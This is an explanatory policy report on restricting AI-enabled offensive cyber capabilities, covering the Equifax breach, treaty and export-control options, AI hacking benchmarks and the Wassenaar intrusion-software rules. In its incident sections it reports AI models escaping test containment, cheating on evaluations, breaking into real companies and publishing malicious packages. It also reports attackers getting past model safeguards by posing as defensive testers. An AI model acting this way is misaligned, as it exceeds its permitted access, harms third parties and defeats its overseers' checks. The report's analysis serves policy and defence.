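# Can States Agree to Restrict AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Capabilities?

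## What would a restriction on offensive cyber capabilities restrict?

Offensive cyber capabilities are the software, skills and infrastructure that let someone enter, watch or damage a computer system without its owner's permission. Perhaps fifty countries have them, according to *UN Norms*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Criminal groups and private companies have them too. Since 2013 states have tried to restrain these capabilities with export controls, United Nations norms, bilateral pledges and voluntary codes. AI systems can now carry out much of a break-in with little human direction, and governments have begun to discuss limits on those systems.

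Arms control usually restricts objects that inspectors can count, such as missiles. A computer intrusion, however, is a sequence of actions, many of which system administrators perform every day with the same software. Following one intrusion from start to finish helps show what an agreement could forbid.

### One intrusion, step by step

In 2017 attackers stole personal data on at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus. *Data Protection* (2018), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the attack unfolded, mostly as Equifax and its security consultant reconstructed it.

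The attack began with reconnaissance. On 10 March 2017, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for one vulnerability, meaning a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. The flaw was in Apache Struts, a common free toolkit for building web applications, and it let an outsider run commands on the server. A US government team had published a warning about it two days earlier. The scan found the flawed version on the server that ran the web page where consumers disputed errors in their credit files.

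Defenders also scan for vulnerabilities. Equifax searched its own network for the same flaw about a week after the warning, but its scan missed the dispute page. The company had also sent the warning to an out-of-date mailing list, so the people who should have installed the patch never received it. Because the flaw was public and a patch existed, it was not a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

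The intruders then used an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, to get into the server. Investigators never learned where they got it. The intruders confirmed that they could run commands but took nothing. The theft started on 13 May, in what Equifax described as a separate incident, so the thieves may not have been the people who ran the first scan.

Specialists also fire exploits at working servers in penetration tests, in which an organisation asks them to break into its systems and report how they did it. In one such exercise run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the team got in through a known vulnerability in an unpatched web server, much as the Equifax intruders had. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another, in which the team entered through a web shell (a small script that accepts commands from outside) that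 earlier security testers had left behind.

An attacker who has broken into a machine needs a way to send it commands and receive replies. Security specialists call this channel, and the servers at the attacker's end, command and control. The Equifax attackers hid their channel in encrypted connections that the dispute page already used. In a 2024 break-in at a US federal agency, which CISA investigated, the attackers exploited a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, 11 days after the flaw was disclosed. They then installed Stowaway, a free program that relays traffic, so that their own server on the internet could reach the agency's internal machines through a captured web server. They also opened a second connection, probably as a backup.

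The agency's defenders used monitoring software with a similar design. It runs on the agency's machines, reports to a central console and can cut a machine off on command. The software flagged Stowaway on 15 July, but nobody noticed the alert, and the intruders stayed until the end of the month.

From the first machine, attackers move on to others. At Equifax, they found a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move from the 3 databases connected with the dispute page to 48 unrelated ones. At the federal agency, attackers guessed passwords by brute force and listed user accounts, running programs and network settings with the same commands that administrators use to troubleshoot a server.

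In the last step, the theft itself, the Equifax attackers ran about 9,000 database queries and sent the results out in small portions over ordinary encrypted web connections. Equifax had a device for inspecting such traffic, but the device couldn't read the encrypted data because a digital certificate it needed had expired months earlier. The operation lasted about 76 days. Afterwards, Equifax reconstructed the attackers' queries and reran them on a separate system to find out whose records had been stolen.

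Neither investigation mentions a zero-day, and the federal agency's attackers worked largely with tools that anyone can download. GAO notes that off-the-shelf tools are usually enough, and that attackers tend to save custom-built ones for targets whose defences justify them. An agreement that covered only rare or specially built software would therefore have affected neither break-in, and extending it to common tools would have restricted defenders too. In the 2024 case, the attackers found their way in with a vulnerability scanner, and CISA afterwards advised organisations to scan their internet-facing systems continuously. The owner's permission is what distinguishes a security test from an attack at each step, and it does not show up in the code.

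### Having, transferring and using

An agreement can limit having a capability, transferring it, or using it. Each limit applies to different people and leaves different things unrestricted.

A limit on possessing offensive cyber capabilities applies even if they are never used. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2023), a reprint of the treaty opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires its parties to criminalise possession of a program designed primarily for hacking, if the holder intends to commit an offence with it. The intent condition is necessary because security testers keep the same programs, and the treaty expressly exempts authorised testing. A comparable limit on states would be far more demanding, because governments would have to give up exploits they hold in reserve. RUSI assesses that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations.

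Limits on transfer apply when a capability is sold or delivered. For example, a group of companies, the Intellexa alliance, developed and sold the spyware Predator. A transfer rule could require the seller to obtain a government licence before supplying Predator to a foreign police force. The rule would not affect a police force that already had a copy or wrote its own spyware. The 2013 Wassenaar rules on "intrusion software" are transfer limits. Such limits can be difficult to apply in practice. In the Equifax case, states would have had to enforce one against a supplier whom nobody has identified.

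A limit on use restricts what states may do with their cyber tools but lets them keep the tools. In 2015 the United States and China each promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their own companies, but both could keep their hacking units and software.

It can be unclear whether a state has used a capability or only holds it. A state may break into another country's power grid, leave malware there and never trigger it. Diplomats call this pre-positioning. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, defines it as covert placement that signals possible disruption or coercion later. The state has used an exploit to get in, but it has not yet used the malware to break anything. RUSI proposes a rule against pre-positioning in peacetime, and any text that forbids "use" would have to specify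 whether pre-positioning counts.

### Four kinds of instrument

States can write any of these limits into several kinds of document, and the choice decides who is legally bound.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, while signing only announces an intention to join. The cybercrime treaties require each party to pass criminal laws, which bind the people and companies under its jurisdiction. The Budapest treaty's article on hacking tools does not limit what a party's own army or intelligence service may hold. A state may also join without applying the rule on tools, as long as it still criminalizes selling or distributing stolen passwords and other access codes.

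The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a newer treaty intended for worldwide adoption, repeats that arrangement almost word for word. Azerbaijan has already used the opt-out, and will prosecute most tool offences as crimes only if they cause serious harm. The convention does not yet bind anyone because it needs forty ratifications. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) counted 96 signatories but only three ratifications in early December 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and includes China and Russia among the signatories. The United States has not signed.

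An export control is a national rule that requires a government licence before an item goes abroad. It is legally binding, but only on exporters within the jurisdiction of the country that imposes it. The government can grant the licence, so the control is not a ban, and it does not restrain that government's own hackers. States often coordinate their controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that agrees by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). The lists have legal force in a member state only once that state writes them into its own law.

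Norms are legally non-binding statements of how states should behave. UN negotiators agreed on eleven for cyberspace in 2015. Mraz distinguishes "obligations", which are duties under international law, from "commitments" such as these norms, which all UN members have endorsed but which carry only political weight. The 2015 promise between the United States and China was also a commitment, but between only two governments.

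Confidence-building measures are even less demanding. They are voluntary steps, such as a hotline between capitals or an exchange of information, that make misunderstanding less likely without limiting capabilities. The idea comes from Cold War Europe, where governments gave notice of troop movements so that an exercise would not be mistaken for an invasion. Advance notice is less suited to hacking, which depends on surprise. RUSI suggests that states could instead tell each other the size of their cyber forces, their military doctrines and, in general terms, their budgets.

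### Espionage, sabotage and crime

States also sort intrusions by purpose, such as espionage, sabotage or crime. Pytlak's survey of events in 2023, *Governance of cyberspace and the malicious use of information and communications technology*, describes a clear case of each. In the espionage case, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into US government email and took an estimated 60,000 messages from ten State Department accounts. In the sabotage case, a December attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telephone operator, cut off mobile and internet service and reportedly disrupted air-raid sirens and cash machines. The criminal case was the MOVEit hack, a mass data theft that affected more than 2,000 organisations and 62 million people.

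Governments will sign treaties about cybercrime, which they negotiate under the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, separately from the UN committee that deals with disarmament and security. That committee's cyber talks routinely leave out espionage, as RUSI recounts, and have dealt with offensive operations only in general terms. The major cyber powers prefer this because they spy on one another and intend to continue.

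When the United States charged four members of the Chinese military with the Equifax data theft in 2020, it was unusually explicit about why it treated the operation as a crime. The charges remain allegations. *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the indictment, says the four hid their location by routing traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries. In *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr said domestic criminal law should normally leave traditional military and intelligence work alone. He made an exception because the hackers had indiscriminately taken vast amounts of civilians' data, and he maintained that the United States itself collects information only for legitimate national security purposes. Other governments can draw the line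 between legitimate intelligence work and crime differently.

A limit on offensive cyber capabilities is hard to draft because the early steps of an intrusion look alike whatever its purpose. A company that discovers an intruder early may be unable to tell whether they plan to read, sell or erase its files. Banning the techniques would therefore also ban espionage, which the major powers will not give up. States could exempt espionage by banning only certain purposes, but someone would then have to prove what the intruder intended.

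### Three tests for a limit

Any proposed limit, whether on hacking tools or on AI systems that can use them, has to pass three tests.

A restriction has to be defined clearly enough that two governments would agree on whether a given program, sale or operation falls under it. Existing talks have not produced agreed definitions even for basic terms. RUSI expects no agreed definition of the use of force in cyberspace, because major states want to keep that judgement for themselves.

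States also have to be able to check whether others are complying with a restriction without relying on their word. Under nuclear agreements, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit declared sites. RUSI considers a cyber equivalent technically difficult and politically unacceptable.

The limit also has to be enforceable, which means a state that breaks it must stand to lose something. That requires attribution, or establishing who carried out an operation. In the Equifax case, attribution took American investigators two years.

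## How far can AI systems carry out an intrusion on their own?

An intrusion like the one at Equifax used to need people at every step. AI systems can now carry out the whole sequence, from the first scan to the theft of data, against targets with weak defences. It is much less certain that they can do so against an organisation that monitors its network closely, because most tests do not include such monitoring.

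In an autonomous intrusion, an AI system breaks into a computer system, choosing and carrying out most steps without human direction. These AI systems are language models running as agents. A program passes the model's output to tools such as a command line, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this until the model finishes the task or the budget runs out.

### Controlled tests

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a tester hides a piece of data (the "flag") on a machine, and the agent must break in and retrieve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a set of these challenges at four levels of difficulty. To test whether models can combine skills over a longer attack, AISI also built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where capturing each machine lets the agent reach the next.

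*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on the ranges, describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Human experts would need about 20 hours for the corporate network attack, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The agent receives an objective but not the steps for reaching it. It starts with access to the network, so the ranges do not test the initial break-in.

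The paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a run improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the paper found no point at which the gains stopped. An attacker with more money can therefore get further with the same model by buying more computing power.

Newer models did much better. In tests that AISI reported later in 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts, as had an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Each had only ten attempts, so chance could explain some of the difference between three and six completions.

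Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These results are hard to compare because companies choose different tests, but models from several companies have been scored on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack exercises from the security testing company Irregular. It counts only complete successes. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects the scores. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

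These results are weak evidence of how agents would perform against well-defended targets. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. An agent that tries thousands of passwords can succeed there, but an attentive corporate security team might detect and stop it within minutes. This difference matters less when victims overlook their own alarms, as the US federal agency did in 2024.

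### The November 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence from a real operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for work ranging from reconnaissance to data staging (collecting stolen files in one place before removing them).

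The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers had told the model that the job was defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm. This pretence was plausible because a model cannot reliably check whether a system's owner has given permission.

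Anthropic estimates that the AI agent did 80 to 90% of the work and people did the rest. This estimate measures the share of the work, not its difficulty. The campaign is strong evidence that a state's hackers found an AI agent useful enough to hand it most of an operation. They used a commercial model much weaker than those that followed in 2026.

### Accidental intrusions in 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems without anyone instructing them to. The best-known case began at OpenAI in July. According to OpenAI's technical report, models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into other systems, including some of OpenAI's own. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

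Two models took part, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. For the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). While looking for a way to cheat on the evaluation, the models exploited a zero-day vulnerability. OpenAI later counted four compromised services in all, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed warning signs weeks earlier.

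The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

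All four happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In each run, a single agent actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it identified the target as real in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

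The techniques were mostly basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. Even so, the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. The incidents supply some of the evidence missing from the simulated ranges, since they involved real networks with whatever defences their owners had installed. But the research model found a weak target by trying thousands, a method that suits criminals who will rob anyone. The incidents are weaker evidence about attacks by a spy service that wants files from one particular ministry and so cannot switch to an easier target.

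Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. By September it had changed its mind, and it now also blames the models' tendency to explain away evidence that a target is real and their recklessness in pursuit of a task. In a simulated replication of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

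AISI had its own accident in late July, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the 122 runs, which used several models, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Cyber Daily. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed further, milder cases of unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites, with minimal impact.

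The accidents also complicate any state agreement whose limits depend on purpose. A government investigating the Hugging Face breach from outside would have seen a capable intruder using a zero-day, but could not have told from the intrusion itself that no person had chosen the target.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave access, through Project Glasswing, to selected organisations that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had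 anything comparable.

Members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to the restricted model on the day of the announcement and kept using it, though not for hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating.

Sceptics suspected the claims were exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for a known one as separate skills, both of which an attack needs.

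AI models' ability to build exploits clearly jumped. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had looked similarly capable because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and because both scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

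Newer tests made top scores harder to reach. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It scores how far the model gets through 16 levels of control, ending with the ability to run any code. In another experiment, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview recent security patches and asked for exploits against machines that had not installed them. The model built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Such work had previously depended on a small number of specialists.

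The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with a large increase in spending on finding vulnerabilities. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity.

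Epoch AI also looked at curl, a widely used data-transfer library that is among the most carefully audited software in the world. Several AI tools had reportedly scanned it before. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla had far more to fix in Firefox. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), it credits both the more capable models and its own improved methods for directing them.

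Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Both save human time, which was often the scarce resource. Mythos 5, released in June, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in the same tests.

### How quickly the capability spreads

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because the model ran only on computers that the company or its partners controlled. Developers can't restrict open-weight models this way, because anyone can download, copy and run the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

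In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards. Z.ai published a higher score for GLM-5.3 on the CyberGym benchmark than for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Epoch AI regards CyberGym as essentially saturated, so the score is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is more capable. On the harder ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed both American models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular recorded some successful multistage attacks by GLM-5.3 and also caught it cheating to reach correct answers.

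Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October finding that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a similar lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

If an agreement had bound only the companies that led the field in April 2026, anyone could still have downloaded a model of about the same ability by October or November, on Epoch AI's estimate. This may have happened sooner, since Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in late September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview had already arrived. A limit on a few companies therefore delays the spread of a capability by about half a year, which is roughly how long other companies would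 take to catch up if the covered ones stopped improving their models.

No one can recall a model's weights once they are published. A company that hosts its own model can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts, which is how Anthropic detected and disrupted the 2025 espionage campaign. When a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer gets no such records. Z.ai built safeguards into GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to bypass them in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

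Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers also met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in a test environment. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, and succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

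Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. However, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments before they could attack Firefox at that cost. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no working attack. The researchers expected open-weight models to improve, and said Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, might be stronger at this kind of work.

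Some commentators had given up on restricting access well before this. In June, Uren (2026) agreed in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) that the capability could no longer be kept from malicious users. Delaying their access can still be useful, however. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing's partners with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during their head start. How much those months helped depends on how many of the flaws software makers fixed and how many users installed the fixes.

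### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Mozilla makes the most optimistic case for defenders. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Software makers used to aim only to make exploits too expensive for most attackers. Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders now "have a chance to win, decisively". Defenders can search their full source code before release, and a repaired flaw is useless to attackers once everyone has the update.

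Small organisations can benefit too. AISI spent less than £150 using a leading model to search its own cloud systems, and found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user read other users' data. After the OpenAI models broke in, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines to help it respond, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai defends its release by arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools.

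The argument that AI favours attackers rests on the delay between a fix's release and its installation. Publishing a fix reveals where the flaw was, and AI models now turn that information into an exploit within a day or two, so publishing more fixes also gives attackers more to work from. An organisation as slow to patch as Equifax was would be in greater danger today. AI may also help criminals with tasks other than writing exploits. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most criminal groups back, so a private agent that helps with many tasks could change their work more than a supply of new exploits would.

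None of this settles the overall balance, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it. Researchers cannot tell from counts of repaired bugs how many attacks the repairs prevented, or from laboratory exploits how many attacks will succeed. The evidence is consistent with gains for defenders who can find flaws and deliver updates quickly, and losses for those who run old software or patch late. Governments have systems in both groups. An agreement that took these models away from everyone would protect the slow patchers, but it would also deprive Mozilla and AISI of the tools they used to find flaws in their own software.

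## What did the 2013 Wassenaar rules on intrusion software control?

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to require export licences for some hacking and surveillance tools. The requirement covered systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with "intrusion software", and the technical knowledge for developing it. The members defined intrusion software broadly but did not control the software itself.

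### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 states that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China. COCOM ended in March 1994, and 33 states founded its replacement in 1996. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that the new group is looser. It has no declared target countries, and members cannot veto each other's sales. The group had 41 members in 2013, and India became the 42nd in 2017. Its members include Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Japan and every European Union country except Cyprus. China, Israel and Brazil are not members.

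According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the members normally meet once a year, in December. Because they decide by consensus, a single government can block a new entry or a change to an existing one. The deliberations are confidential, so outsiders may never learn which government blocked a proposal. The members maintain two lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries for military items such as tanks and missiles. The dual-use list has nine categories, and the intrusion software rules are in the fourth, computers.

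Members add new Wassenaar controls to their own laws at different times. The European Union added intrusion software to its control list in 2015 (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Israel is not a member, but its law adopts Wassenaar controls automatically. Each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Every six months, members report the arms they have sold to countries outside the group, along with certain dual-use sales and refusals. No central body can overrule or penalise a government that grants a licence carelessly.

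### Why Britain and France proposed new controls

When Arab governments fell in 2011, their archives showed which foreign companies had supplied their security services. The Carnegie Endowment's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), a briefing to the US Helsinki Commission, traces the 2013 rules to those discoveries. North American and European companies had sold surveillance technology to agencies in countries including Libya and Bahrain. The French company Amesys, whose Eagle system intercepted internet traffic, supplied Libya. Campaigners in Britain focused on FinFisher, spyware from the British-German company Gamma International.

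Earlier export rules did not cover some of these products. Britain reportedly controlled FinFisher in 2012 only because it contained encryption, which was already on the lists. Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a study for the digital rights group Access, gives this example. It compares the new rules with the manuals and sales brochures of real products.

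Britain and France, which had faced particular criticism for allowing such exports, each submitted a proposal. The French proposal covered systems that monitor internet traffic. The British one was titled "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)", according to *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* (Omanovic, 2013). "Advanced persistent threat" is the security industry's term for a well-resourced intruder who stays inside a network for a long time. The members adopted both proposals but replaced the British title with the milder "intrusion software".

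The campaigners were concerned about human rights, whereas Wassenaar's stated purpose is international security. CSCB's *Export Controls Agreed on Electronic Surveillance Tools*, a notice from Canada's customs brokers, attributes the new controls to possible harm to international and regional security and stability. The entries do not mention human rights, so each government decided whether a buyer's record of repression counted against a sale.

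### The definition of intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records one new definition and three new entries on intrusion software. The quotations below come from the Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015), which kept the 2013 wording.

A program had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, its makers must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". Monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, track what happens on a device. Protective countermeasures are techniques that ensure code runs safely. The list's examples include sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot reach the rest of the device, and address space layout randomisation, which shuffles the locations of code and data in memory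 so that an attacker cannot predict them.

These technical notes narrow the definition. A virus's tricks for hiding are not protective countermeasures in the list's sense, because they do not help code run safely. Antivirus software therefore does not meet the definition just because it defeats those tricks, as an early comment on the Export Law Blog suggested it might.

Second, the program had to do at least one of two things. One was to extract or modify data on a computer or other network-capable device, such as a phone or smart meter. The other was to change the "standard execution path" of a program, meaning the sequence of instructions it would normally follow, so that it runs instructions from outside. Spyware typically extracts data, while many exploits change the execution path.

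The list excludes some legitimate software that might otherwise fit:

- hypervisors, which let one machine run several operating systems
- debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which programmers use to examine how software works
- digital rights management, which restricts the copying of films, games and other media
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover equipment.

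The definition does not mention the owner's permission, which separates a security test from an attack. Only the exclusion for tracking software comes close to addressing permission, because it depends partly on who installs the program.

### What needed a licence

The requirement to get a licence came from separate entries, not from the definition itself. Each entry's letter shows the type of item it covers: A for equipment, D for software and E for technology.

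- 4.A.5 covered systems, equipment and components made or adapted specially for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software.
- 4.D.4 covered software made or adapted for the same four purposes.
- 4.E.1.c covered "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software.

Anderson illustrates the four purposes with products from FinFisher and its Italian competitor Hacking Team. Both companies sold a console that police officers could use to configure the spyware and read what it collected, which corresponds to generation and operation. For delivery, both sold network injectors, devices that sit inside an internet provider's network and insert spyware into ordinary files as the target downloads them. For communication, servers gathered the stolen data and relays disguised where it was going.

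"Technology" here means the specific information needed to make or use a product. It can be technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. "Development" includes every stage before serial production, from design research to testing prototypes. So a company could export finished intrusion software without a licence but might need one to teach a foreign partner how to write it.

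Two general entries extended the controls. 4.D.1.a covered software specially designed for developing or producing the controlled equipment and software, and 4.E.1.a covered technology for developing, producing or using them. Because 4.E.1.a included use, it may have covered training customers after a sale. Anderson concludes that such training needed no licence because 4.E.1.c is limited to development, but does not account for 4.E.1.a. However, the list exempts the minimum information needed to install and operate an item once a government has authorised its export.

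The drafters left intrusion software itself out of the controls because controlling malware would have made it harder for researchers and antivirus companies to send one another samples, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. The campaign group had spoken to experts involved in the negotiations.

The scope of the controls also depended on the words "specially designed". Under US rules, an item generally qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for meeting the description in the control. Most countries had no definition, according to Privacy International, but the negotiators believed that a product did not need a licence merely because someone could use it with spyware. By that reasoning, a general-purpose AI model that can write exploits would probably fall outside the entries, while one trained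 specifically to produce intrusion software would be harder to classify.

The rules exempted widely available software. The General Software Note, which applies across most of the dual-use list, exempts software "in the public domain", meaning that people may pass it on without restriction, even if it is copyrighted. The note also exempts products that anyone can buy from stock and install without substantial help from the supplier. Stowaway, the free program that intruders used at the US federal agency in 2024, would have been exempt.

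Oddly, these exemptions meant that Blackshades, a $40 program on open sale, needed no licence, even though attackers linked to governments had used it against dissidents. FinFisher cost at least €1,170 per target device, and its maker said it sold only to governments, so its supporting systems did not qualify. Anderson defends this result, arguing that governments could prosecute sellers of consumer spyware under other laws.

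The French proposal became entry 5.A.1.j, a much narrower control on internet traffic surveillance. It applies only to systems that can analyse, extract and index the content of traffic on a large carrier's network. The systems must also be specially designed to search by personal identifiers, such as names or email addresses, and to map people's relationships. US officials estimated that only five or six systems would need a licence, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*.

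### Four items under the 2013 wording

Suppose a company sells phone spyware to a foreign police force. The spyware consists mainly of an implant, a program that runs secretly on the target's phone, and a server that controls it. Suppose also that a security firm exports a penetration testing product, and a researcher sends a foreign software maker a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a vulnerability.

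| Item | Is it intrusion software? | Did exporting it require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Control server | No | Yes, under 4.D.4 as software or 4.A.5 as equipment |
| Implant on the phone | Yes | No |
| Penetration-testing product | It may create or deliver intrusion software | Not if generally available; otherwise probably, under 4.D.4 |
| Proof-of-concept exploit | Often, but experts disagree | Probably not for the code; possibly for unpublished know-how, under 4.E.1.c |

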